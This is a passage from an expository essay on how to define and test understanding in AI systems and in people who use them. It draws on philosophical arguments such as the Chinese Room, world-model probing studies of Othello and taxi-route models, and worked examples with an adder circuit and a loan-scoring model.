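An evaluator can use the definition to decide what to look for, but not to calculate a score. Thórisson and colleagues give no unit for accuracy and no rule for weighing it against completeness, so an evaluator couldn't rank a system that represents every element roughly against one that represents half of them perfectly.

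Their account is mainly model-based. They treat prediction, achieving goals, explanation and re-creation as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself. But they define models as information structures that can be used for those four purposes, so having a model requires the ability to use it. On this account, the person who keeps misapplying Newton's law doesn't understand it, because information that he can't use wouldn't count as a model.

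### Understanding and compression

Some computer scientists say that understanding data means compressing them, or describing them more briefly. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, think this is close to the truth. On their account, a system understands a domain if it has an internal model that captures how things in the domain are related and helps the system predict and compress data about them.

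Prediction makes compression possible because nobody needs to store what they can predict. Anyone who sees the pattern in "ABABAB" can replace it with "AB three times". Tycho Brahe catalogued planetary positions, and Johannes Kepler then found three laws that describe how planets move. With these laws, a few numbers about a planet's orbit are enough to work out its position on other days. Isaac Newton's laws explain Kepler's and also cover moons, comets and objects falling on Earth.

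Information theory makes this precise. If a model gives an outcome probability P, recording that outcome takes −log₂ P bits, so the less surprising it is, the less it costs to record. L(M) is the number of bits needed to store model M, and L(D|M) is the number needed to record the data, D, with the model's help. The model compresses the data if L(M) + L(D|M) is less than the cost of storing the data directly. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a learner looks for the model that minimises

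L(D|M) + λL(M)

where D ideally means future data and λ is the weight the learner gives to simplicity.

For example, suppose writing out one measurement of a fall takes 10 bits. A table stores 1,000 old measurements, but none for the times in a new set of 1,000. A formula predicts the new measurements well enough that correcting its errors takes 3 bits per measurement. A large neural network has also learned the effects of air resistance, so correcting its errors takes only 1 bit per measurement.

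| Model | Bits to store the model | Bits to record the new data | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,100 |
| Formula | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 | 3,001 |
| Neural network | 50,000 | 1,000 | 51,000 | 1,500 |

The formula is best if simplicity matters a lot, and the network is best if it matters little. On the old data, however, the table makes no errors, so with λ at 0.01 it would have the lowest total, 100 bits. Because learners have only past data, ignoring simplicity can reward memorising.

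Making a model shorter isn't always an improvement either. Logicians can replace "and", "or" and "not" with a single operator, ↑, which means "not both". They then have only one operator to learn, but they have to write "A or B" as (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B).

Queloz and Beckmann argue that people need simple models because their memory is limited and they have to demonstrate and teach what they understand. An AI system trained only to predict accurately doesn't face those constraints, so its model may predict very well but be too complex to convey. They call this "opaque understanding" and count many deep-learning systems and large climate models as examples.

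Training only for accuracy may not be the whole reason for this opacity, because with enough data a complex model's better predictions can outweigh its added complexity. With a million new measurements instead of 1,000, the invented network would beat the formula even with λ at 1, with a total of about 1.05 million bits compared with the formula's 3 million.

A system can also compress data without understanding what the data are about. A stenographer could shorten Brahe's catalogue with shorthand by using patterns in how he wrote, but that wouldn't help anyone predict where Venus will be, as the patterns Kepler found in planetary motion do. Good compression shows that a system has found some structure, but the sepsis model could have found structure in the hospital's records rather than in the disease.

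### Does understanding depend on who is judging?

Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, make the observer part of the definition. They call this observer the verifier, and they use "composing" to mean turning inputs into an output. In the view of a verifier V, a subject's understanding of an object O is fully characterised by the set

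S = all pairs (inputs, output)

where the inputs are any that V considers related to O, and the output is what the subject produces from them.

For example, a verifier might test whether Charlie understands that the sky is blue by asking him what causes the colour. A more sophisticated verifier might ask him to show her the blue sky of the moon, to see whether he realises this is impossible.

This appears to make understanding depend on who is judging. But two verifiers sometimes disagree only because they have different targets in mind, such as the diagnosis of sepsis and the disease itself, and then both could be right.

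That doesn't resolve every case. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone who can't tell English from French, sees a language model respond sensibly to French, and concludes that it understands English. They call this a failure caused by his mistaken idea of which inputs are English. But he can be mistaken only if there is a standard other than his own opinion. They suggest that another verifier could test his competence as a judge, but then someone would have to judge that verifier too.

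Zhang and colleagues also offer a better way to read the theory. Readers who want an objective account can treat the verifier as a placeholder for a further theory that specifies the right inputs and outputs. Understanding then doesn't depend on the observer, but the definition still lacks its hardest part.

Zhang and colleagues also want to avoid treating the subject as a black box. In one of their examples, Bob drives safely only because he follows the prompts of his car's safety system. An observer can treat Bob and the system as a single subject, or ask how Bob would drive without it. The researchers call anything that improves the outputs in this way a catalyst, and suggest looking for catalysts inside a subject too, such as Charlie's knowledge of optics.

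This helps to explain where good outputs come from, but it doesn't change the definition. In the verifier's view, two systems with the same set S have the same understanding, even if one contains EQUATION and the other an enormous table.

### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that producing the right outputs is not enough for understanding. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether he ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although that isn't in the story.

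Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know it, but the symbols he receives are stories and questions, and the ones he returns are answers as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer would do if the rulebook were its program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

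The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* identifies the argument's target as functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causal role, not the material that plays that role.

According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can do things that the whole doesn't, just as a cell can divide without the whole body dividing.

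Searle also thought the systems reply would lead people to find minds everywhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his example of a stomach, which someone could describe as processing information. But the room can answer questions about a story, which a stomach can't do, so defenders of the reply can reasonably treat the two differently.

Thórisson and Kremelberg, in *Do Machines Understand?* (2017), agree that neither Searle nor the room understands Chinese in any strong sense. They think the room lacks grounding, because nothing in it has checked the rules against experience. A system that built its own rules, tested them and kept them up to date would have the beginnings of understanding. They also object that no realistic rulebook could cover everything people write about.

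Part of Thórisson and Kremelberg's criticism doesn't apply to Searle's argument. They describe the room as translating between English and Chinese, but in Searle's version the questions and answers are both in Chinese. His argument also doesn't depend on the size of the rulebook, since he allows the rules to be any program, including one that generalises.

For the same reason, Searle's argument is also a problem for model-based accounts. Chen and colleagues compare the person in the room to LOOK-UP, but he could just as well be running EQUATION, working out 0.5gt² in unfamiliar symbols without knowing that the result is a distance. If Searle is right, an evaluator who found a perfect model of falling inside a program would not have shown that the program understands falling.

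The requirement about history suggests one way to answer Searle. Perhaps symbols acquire meaning through contact with what they represent, so a robot with cameras and limbs could understand Chinese even if the room can't. He replied that signals from the cameras would reach him as just more symbols.

The hospital's evaluator can ask whether the sepsis model represents the disease correctly without settling this dispute or deciding whether anything in the model means "sepsis" to it. Searle likewise had no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind.

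### A table for every conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores every possible conversation of that length in which one side replies sensibly. After each message, it finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. The machine would pass the test, but Block argued that it has no intelligence of its own, and so whether a system is intelligent depends partly on what happens inside it.

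He was writing about intelligence, but his machine is also a problem for anyone who defines understanding as an ability. It is LOOK-UP with no missing entries, so no new question asked within the time limit would reveal that it only looks up answers.

One response is to accept the conclusion. According to Block, some of his opponents would say that internal differences are irrelevant to whether a system is intelligent if they never affect what it does or would do. This position is consistent, but it implies that searching a long enough list can amount to understanding.

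*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that his machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. For example, a table built for one-hour conversations has no replies for the second hour. Block could make the table longer, but any finite table eventually runs out.

Such a machine is also impossible to build. With only 1,000 sensible messages at each of 60 turns, the table would need 1,000⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't refute Block, who only needed the machine to be conceivable. But a real system that handles a wide enough range of new cases can't be using a table alone and must have some shorter way to produce its answers. Even Dr Decode can therefore treat broad success as good evidence about what is inside a system.

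## How can an observer test whether an AI system understands?

Bieger and Thórisson demonstrate their four tests on an adder, a small electronic circuit. It takes three inputs, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs their sum as two binary digits, X for the ones and Y for the twos. They add delays to the circuit so that an AI system has to reason about time as well as logic.

They write the delays as symbols. To put numbers on them, suppose the circuit is an ordinary adder that works in time steps:

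- R is 1 one step after exactly one of A and B is 1.
- Q is 1 one step after A and B are both 1.
- S copies C after three steps.
- U is 1 whenever exactly one of R and S is 1.
- X copies U after two steps.
- Y is 1 two steps after Q is 1, or two steps after R and S are both 1.

### Four tests on one circuit

The first test is prediction. The observer asks the system what X will do if everything is 0 until time 0, when A and C switch to 1 and stay there.

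| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| U | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

X comes on at time 3 and goes off at time 5. A system that had only memorised sums would correctly give X's final value as 0, because 1 + 0 + 1 is 2, or 10 in binary, but it would miss the two steps when X is on.

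Predictions can also run backwards. Suppose X is 1 at time 9. Then U was 1 at time 7, so R and S differed at that moment. R depends on A and B at time 6, and S depends on C at time 4. Four of the eight possible combinations fit:

| A at time 6 | B at time 6 | C at time 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The right answer is the whole list. If the observer adds that Q was 0 at time 7, that rules out the last row. If he also says that C was 1 at time 4, only the third row is left. Bieger and Thórisson point out that reasoning from effects to causes often can't give one certain answer, even for a system that understands the circuit perfectly, so they suggest choosing questions that have only one answer.

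In the proposed second test, achieving goals, everything starts at 0 and the system must set X to 1 before time 10 while Q stays at 0. The system controls A and B, and can see C but not change it.

With the delays above, this is too easy, because a system that had learned only to switch on A would pass. It can switch on A at time 0 and do nothing else. R is then 1 at time 1, before anything C does can have reached S, so X is 1 at time 3. B never comes on, so Q stays at 0.

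Requiring X to be 1 at exactly time 9, whatever C does, takes real planning. The system has to work back from the goal, as in the backward prediction, and then act on what it sees:

1. At time 4, it notes the value of C, which will reach S at time 7.
2. If C was 0, it makes A and B differ at time 6, so that R is 1 at time 7.
3. If C was 1, it sets A and B to 0 at time 6, so that R is 0 at time 7. Setting both to 1 would also turn X on, but it would break the rule about Q.

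The delays also determine whether the task is possible. If C reached S immediately, an opponent who controlled C could always make S match R and X would never come on, so even a system that understood the circuit completely could fail.

The third test asks the system to explain the circuit, not its own decisions. If the observer asks why X went off at time 5 in the first example, a good answer is that C's signal reached S at time 3 and cancelled the effect of A. Bieger and Thórisson wouldn't accept a printout of every value at every step, even though it would contain that answer, because the system has to pick out the causes that matter. For example, if one input of an AND gate has been on all along and the other has just come on, the second input explains the change.

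The system should be able to give an explanation in more or less detail on request, though not necessarily in English. The observer can also ask about an unfamiliar situation. "Explainable AI and the Evaluation of Understanding" gives the example of asking someone who knows tennis how to play it in microgravity. Such questions help show whether the system has a working model or has only memorised statements.

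The last test is creation or re-creation. A system that understands logic gates should be able to build an OR gate from one AND gate and three NOT gates, because "A or B" means the same as "not (not-A and not-B)". An observer could also ask it to build the whole adder from the same kinds of gates. For phenomena that can't be built, such as a solar system, re-creation means producing a model that leaves nothing unexplained.

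### What a pass or a failure shows

A system can take a shortcut on each test by predicting from a table, reaching a goal by a fixed routine, reciting an explanation, or copying a wiring diagram. Bieger and Thórisson think a system without understanding could pass some of the tests but would be unlikely to pass all four.

They don't prove this, but it is plausible, because the shortcuts for different tasks have little in common. A good model of the circuit helps with every task, but a table of sums doesn't help anyone build an adder from spare parts. The argument is weaker for a language model trained on much of the internet, which contains sums, explanations and diagrams for ordinary adders. The observer can strengthen it by changing the delays or the wiring, so that a memorised answer is no longer correct.

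A failure is even harder to interpret. If a system answers that X stays at 0 throughout the first example, it may have the wrong delay for C, or it may have every delay right but track time incorrectly. On the backward question, it may have a perfect model but be unable to reason from effects to causes, or to give more than one answer. Bieger and Thórisson therefore recommend testing small parts separately. The observer could ask when S changes, then U, then X, and see where the answers first go wrong.

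### Testing the student as well as the teacher

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding version of the explanation test. It builds on the view of the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks that scientists understand a phenomenon when they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's typical consequences without exact calculation. For instance, someone who understands the adder can see, without filling in another table, that a longer delay on C would keep X on for longer.

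Krenn and colleagues propose a test in which a teacher, either a person or a machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student. A human referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations in a variety of contexts, the teacher has scientific understanding by this test.

This makes reciting a memorised lecture less useful, because the student has to answer questions the lecture didn't cover. But the referee compares the teacher and the student only with each other, and two equally poor explanations are also hard to tell apart. Krenn and colleagues guard against this only by requiring the explanations to be "non-trivial". A second student, taught by a human expert, would give the referee a better standard.

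A good teacher could fail the test because the student is weak, so failing doesn't show that the teacher lacks understanding. Krenn and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the theory is true, so passing doesn't show that it is. That may be acceptable in philosophy of science, where false theories can be illuminating, but a hospital would also need to know whether a machine's theory of sepsis was right.

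They also believe that a machine that truly understands something should always be able to explain it to people, even if it goes far beyond what experts know. This rules out what Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding", so the test can't detect such understanding if it exists.

### Reading a game board inside a model

All these tests can be run using only a system's answers, which is called black-box testing. White-box testing also involves examining the system's internal workings. In *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues usually prefer black-box tests for comparing very different systems, such as people and machines, but say that looking inside can be informative when assessing understanding.

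The best-known example involves Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs by trapping them in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random but legal games. The model learned to continue the lists without being shown a board or the rules.

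On new games, its top choice was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

The researchers then used probes to look for the board. A probe is a small model trained to read a particular piece of information from another model's internal activity, in this case whether a square is empty, black or white. Their best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe wasn't simply working out the board by itself.

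But a model may contain information it never uses, so Li and colleagues altered the model's internal activity until the probe indicated a different board, for example with one disc changed from white to black. If the model was using this internal board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. They counted the legal moves it missed and the illegal ones it included. Judged against the new board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the alteration and 0.12 with it. The alteration worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, reducing the average from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

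This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model had an internal board and that its moves depended on that board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the case "compelling" evidence that a language model can track a changing situation.

Li and colleagues' simplest probes, which were linear and so could only add up weighted signals, failed, getting at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes that looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked well. An observer who can't find something inside a model may therefore be looking for it in the wrong form.

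Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), found that such a probe works even on a single-layer Othello model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and also concluded that models can learn the board from moves alone. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one network, but it still concerns a game with simple, complete rules, and the original result is four years old.

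### A taxi model and its map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argued that legal moves and accurate probes can make a model look better than it is. They trained models on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a starting point and destination followed by directions such as "north, north-east, east". Some models learned from the shortest routes, some from routes varied slightly to allow for traffic, and some from random routes.

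If a model correctly represents the taxi's location, its predictions shouldn't depend on how the taxi got there. Two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination leave the taxi with the same legal ways to continue. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the models treated such pairs alike, and a perfect score was 1.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Treats equivalent routes alike |
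|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 |
| Varied shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 |
| Random | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 |

The researchers also tried to draw the street map that each model's directions implied. The random-route model's map contained impossible streets. Some were labelled north-west but ran east, and others would have needed flyovers. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional slips didn't seem to explain the impossible streets.

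The weakness showed up in practice when the researchers added detours. Without detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's rides were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, this fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The random-route model was much less affected, with 93% of rides still valid when they replaced half its turns and 51% when they replaced three-quarters.

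For two years, this was a standard example of a model that predicts well without a coherent picture of its world. But in September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the random-route model's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from this activity at least 90% of the time. A probe could also identify which intersection a legal move would lead to in 89.2% of cases.

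They then tested whether the model used this map, using a method similar to Li and colleagues' with Othello. They changed the position recorded inside the model to a different intersection next to the destination, and checked whether the model chose the turn that would be right from there. It did in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they changed the position to a random intersection and 0% when they left it unchanged.

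According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model drew impossible streets because it sometimes loses track of the taxi's position, even though its map is good. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the taxi's real position gets weak, the pattern for another intersection can take over, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is.

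This happens mostly on long trips, which were rare in its training. Its training trips began 9 moves from the destination, but half of the trips in the map test began at least 32 moves away. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so more than a quarter still failed.

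The test of equivalent routes had a similar problem. In all 146 pairs that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had correctly registered that both routes ended at the same intersection. Its errors came later, during the continuations.

Judging this model only by its mistakes would have led an observer to the wrong diagnosis, as Bieger and Thórisson warned. But the new analysis doesn't show that all the taxi models had good maps. In the models trained on shortest and varied shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively. And a passenger in the random-route taxi might not care whether its errors came from a bad map or from losing track of its position.

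Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, retrained models on the taxi data and tested them more fairly. They kept the test trips within the range of the training trips, so that poor long-distance planning wouldn't be mistaken for a bad map. They also found that networks with more layers did substantially better. One of their models, which had also learned to predict its own next internal state, represented the streets best in Beckmann and colleagues' comparison.

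All these studies rely on a complete answer key, such as the exact rules of Othello or a street map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their measures work only where the world has a limited number of states and known rules for moving between them. An evaluator of a sepsis model has no comparable answer key.

### Predicting orbits and defining concepts

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a strange formula that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

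The model seems to have been closer to Kepler than to Newton, because it could continue an orbit but couldn't apply what it had learned to a different question about the same planets. This supports Bieger and Thórisson's view that prediction is the weakest test to use alone. After the taxi reanalysis, however, it is less clear whether the model lacked anything like Newton's law or contained something useful that the extra training didn't use.

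In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether language models that can explain a concept can also use it. The title refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them by recognising examples, producing new ones, or editing a text to fit the concept.

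The models defined concepts correctly about 94% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they misjudged whether an example fitted it in more than a quarter of cases, on a task where guessing would be wrong half the time. One model explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

People also make mistakes with concepts they can define, so some gap between defining a concept and applying it is normal. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few well-chosen questions can test a student's understanding because people tend to misunderstand a concept in a limited number of familiar ways, which the questions can rule out. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in ways no person would, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence that it understands.

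The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025. Much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the error rates shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026. The reason for testing both definition and use still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often a particular model fails.

### Which system took the test?

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out, so the benchmark tests whether they can acquire understanding as well as use it. People can solve all of its environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a leading AI model was about 0.5%.

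On 3 September 2026, the foundation published GPT-6 Astra's scores with two different harnesses, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, manages what it can remember and carries out its actions. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that doesn't depend on who made the model, and 99.9% with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's working information.

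Someone who asks whether "Astra" understands these games hasn't yet specified which system, S, they mean. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained system, such as a model by itself, from an embedded system, which also has access to resources such as tools or the internet while it works. They compare embedded systems to graduates who can use pencil and paper in a logic exam. Astra needs a harness to play at all, so the two scores are for two different embedded systems.

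Which score to use depends on the purpose. The foundation uses 62.7% to compare Astra with other models, because it gives them all the same equipment. A company that planned to use Astra with OpenAI's features would have good reason to look at the 99.9%. But that score reflects the features as well as the model, and the 37-point difference doesn't show progress over time, since both results came out on the same day.

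A high score also doesn't show where the understanding comes from. Good memory management could just let a model use what it has worked out, as pencil and paper do for a person, but a harness could also contain strategies that its designers worked out. An observer can check by removing one feature of the harness at a time and rerunning the test, much as one might ask how Bob would drive without his car's safety system.

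### Contamination, shortcuts and human yardsticks

A test measures memory rather than understanding if its answers, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a problem called contamination. Keeping the exact questions secret isn't always enough, because developers can tune a system to a popular type of question. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that even leading models can be overfitted to common benchmarks and struggle when the questions change slightly.

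One remedy is to remove something from the training data, as Li and colleagues did with an Othello opening. That is practical for a small research model but rarely for a commercial one. An observer who can't control the training can generate new problems instead. Bieger and Thórisson describe how to do this for the adder. A program starts the circuit in some state, randomly changes the inputs that the system will control, and uses the resulting state as the goal. The goal is certain to be achievable because the program has just reached it. Choosing states that rarely occur makes the problem harder.

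New questions don't prevent shortcut learning, in which a system relies on a pattern that works in the test but has little to do with the phenomenon. Vafa and colleagues give an extreme example based on Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. In their version, any column with space is a legal move, and play continues until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

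Testing whether an AI system understands a game can require looking further ahead than the next move. Suppose two boards are identical except for one column, which has space for three more discs on the first board and ten on the second. The same next moves are legal on both. The legal moves differ only after three more discs have gone into that column, when a fourth is legal only on the second board. A test has to reach that point to show whether the system can distinguish the two boards.

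The same idea has also been applied to language models, using puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4, a model from 2023, solved every puzzle when the clues fixed all the seats. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, its answers about which further clues were allowed often differed between the two sets, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. Longer tests can introduce other problems, as when the taxi model lost track of its position partway through. Examining the system's internals as well helps to distinguish a system that lacks a model of the world from one that has a model but fails to use it.

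The third objection is that many tests were designed for people. Bieger and colleagues think human tests have severe limits when applied to AI, because AI systems can be built in so many ways that no single account of how a test-taker works fits them all. An exam can overestimate the understanding of a machine that has read thousands of similar exams. It can also underestimate understanding, since a system that can control the adder perfectly but can't write English would fail a written exam about it.

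Chen and colleagues report that the philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks researchers often compare AI with an idealised picture of human performance. He recommends borrowing from comparative psychology, which has long had to design tests that are fair to different species. For the adder, this could mean letting a system answer by operating the circuit, and giving people the same problems under the same conditions. If people also fail the backward prediction, a machine's failure on it is poor evidence that the machine lacks something people have.

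Bieger and colleagues would also test a system more than once, because a single exam shows only what it can do on one day, and a general-purpose system has to cope with situations that nobody planned for. They suggest measuring how much time and information the system needs to learn a new task, and how much its existing knowledge helps. An observer could change the adder's wiring, let the system experiment with it, and count the trials it needs to pass the four tests again.

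## What must each kind of understanding establish?

The circuit itself is the answer key for the adder tests. If an AI system predicts that X will stay at 0 and the circuit then turns X on, the system is wrong. But if the observer tests whether an engineer understands the AI system by asking her what it will predict for X, the right answer is 0. She gets the question wrong if she answers with what the circuit will actually do.

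A mistake the system makes about the circuit counts against its understanding of the circuit, but it is also one of the facts the engineer has to know to understand the system. This is the main difference between the two kinds of understanding, and it affects what an observer has to show in each case.

### What a person has to get right

To show that a person understands an AI system's decisions, an observer must establish that the explanation the person relies on is true of the system, that she grasps it, and that she grasps it well enough for what she wants to do.

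Philosophers disagree about how true an explanation has to be. According to Chen and colleagues, those who insist on truth accept that a frictionless plane helps people understand motion, but attribute this to what the idealisation gets right. Páez mentions a middle position, that only the central claims have to be true. This suits explanations of AI if someone works out which claims are central for the person concerned. In an explanation of the invented lender's decisions, rounding every debt to the nearest £100 would rarely matter, but leaving out the one-third rule would.

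A true explanation is no use to someone who can't follow it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) separates the evidence for an explanation from people's understanding of it, because weak evidence calls for more investigation, while a confused reader needs teaching or practice. The paper is mainly about what people learn from AI about the world, but the distinction applies equally to explanations of AI systems.

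How much a person needs to understand depends on her purpose. For example, Zhu and colleagues say a materials scientist and a community representative can each understand a new technology well enough for their own work without knowing the same things. Páez says that nobody expects a doctor or parole officer to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. He complains that many researchers nevertheless build explanations for themselves instead of the intended users, which Tim Miller and colleagues called "the inmates running the asylum". A person's purpose doesn't affect whether an explanation is true.

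### What a system has to get right

To show that an AI system understands a phenomenon, an observer must establish that the system's model fits the phenomenon, that this model drives the system's behaviour, and that the model still works in unfamiliar cases.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a world model of an outbreak that would preserve the spatial and causal relationships between people in a population. Suppose an AI system contains an accurate map of who can infect whom, but forecasts next week's cases by adding 10% to this week's. The forecast doesn't use the map. If the system does use the map, an observer still has to check what happens when something changes, such as a school closing.

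Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether such internal information drives behaviour in AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They took puzzles on familiar strategic themes, with 100 positions for each theme, and looked for a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the theme. They then pushed the activity in that direction:

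new activity = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v

Here z is the original activity, v is the direction for the theme, and ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ are their lengths. α sets how much of the original activity to replace, and β sets the strength of the push. After this change, the network found the right move more often in puzzles on that theme. The directions that best identified a theme in new positions also produced the largest improvements. This is good evidence that the network uses these themes to choose moves, and doesn't merely contain information about them.

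### Two answer keys

Understanding a model and understanding the condition it predicts must be tested against different answers. Suppose a sepsis model is right about eight of ten patients. One doctor correctly predicts the model's output for all ten, including its two errors. Her colleague correctly identifies which of the ten have sepsis. If the hospital marks both doctors' answers against the model's outputs, the first doctor scores ten and her colleague scores eight. If it marks them against the true diagnoses, the scores are reversed. A hospital that used the diagnoses to test understanding of the model would conclude that the colleague understood it better, although she may know nothing about it.

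| | A person understands an AI system's decisions | An AI system understands a phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| Understander | A doctor, developer, auditor or applicant | The AI system, including any tools it uses |
| Target | One decision, or the system as a whole | A part of the world, such as sepsis |
| Standard of correctness | What the system does, errors included | What happens in the world |
| Evidence | She predicts its errors as well as its correct outputs, and can repair it | It succeeds in unfamiliar cases, and changing its internal model changes its behaviour to match |
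| Typical false positive | She finds an explanation convincing, or predicts correct outputs from her own medical knowledge | It has memorised the answers, or relies on a shortcut such as how the hospital keeps records |

A doctor's understanding of a model is easier to test than the model's understanding of sepsis, because an examiner can run the model on as many invented patients as he likes and see each output immediately, which he can't do with real patients. But a developer can replace the model overnight, and the doctor's understanding of it would then be out of date even though nothing about sepsis had changed.

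### Giving a person the four tests

Bieger and Thórisson designed their four tests for AI systems, but an observer can also use them to test a person's understanding of an AI system. The invented lender shows why predictions alone aren't enough. Its model calculates a score by subtracting debt from income, both in thousands of pounds, and subtracts another ten points if the debt is more than a third of the income. An applicant needs a score of at least 20 to get a loan.

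Suppose the examiner asks for predictions only about applicants who earn £30,000. Someone who has never heard of the one-third rule and just subtracts debt from income will get every decision right, because at that income both calculations lead to refusal for anyone who owes more than £10,000. The calculations give different decisions for an applicant with an income of £45,000 and debts of £20,000. Simple subtraction gives her 25 points and a loan, but the rule reduces her score to 15, so the lender refuses her.

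To test whether a person can **steer or repair** the model, the examiner could ask who would benefit if the lender scrapped the one-third rule. Nobody on £30,000 would, but someone on £45,000 could owe up to £25,000 and still get a loan, up from £15,000 now.

For the **explanation** test, the person has to pick out what mattered in a particular case. The rule explains why the applicant on £45,000 didn't get a loan, because she would have got one without it. It doesn't explain why the original applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, didn't get one. Even without the rule, she would have 18 points, which isn't enough.

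**Building an equivalent** is easy for the lender's model and can be too easy for a neural network. Anyone with the network's file can copy it, and developers can train a smaller "student" network to imitate a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation, without understanding either. The test is informative only if the person has to build the equivalent from parts she can explain and the examiner then checks that it makes the same mistakes as the original.

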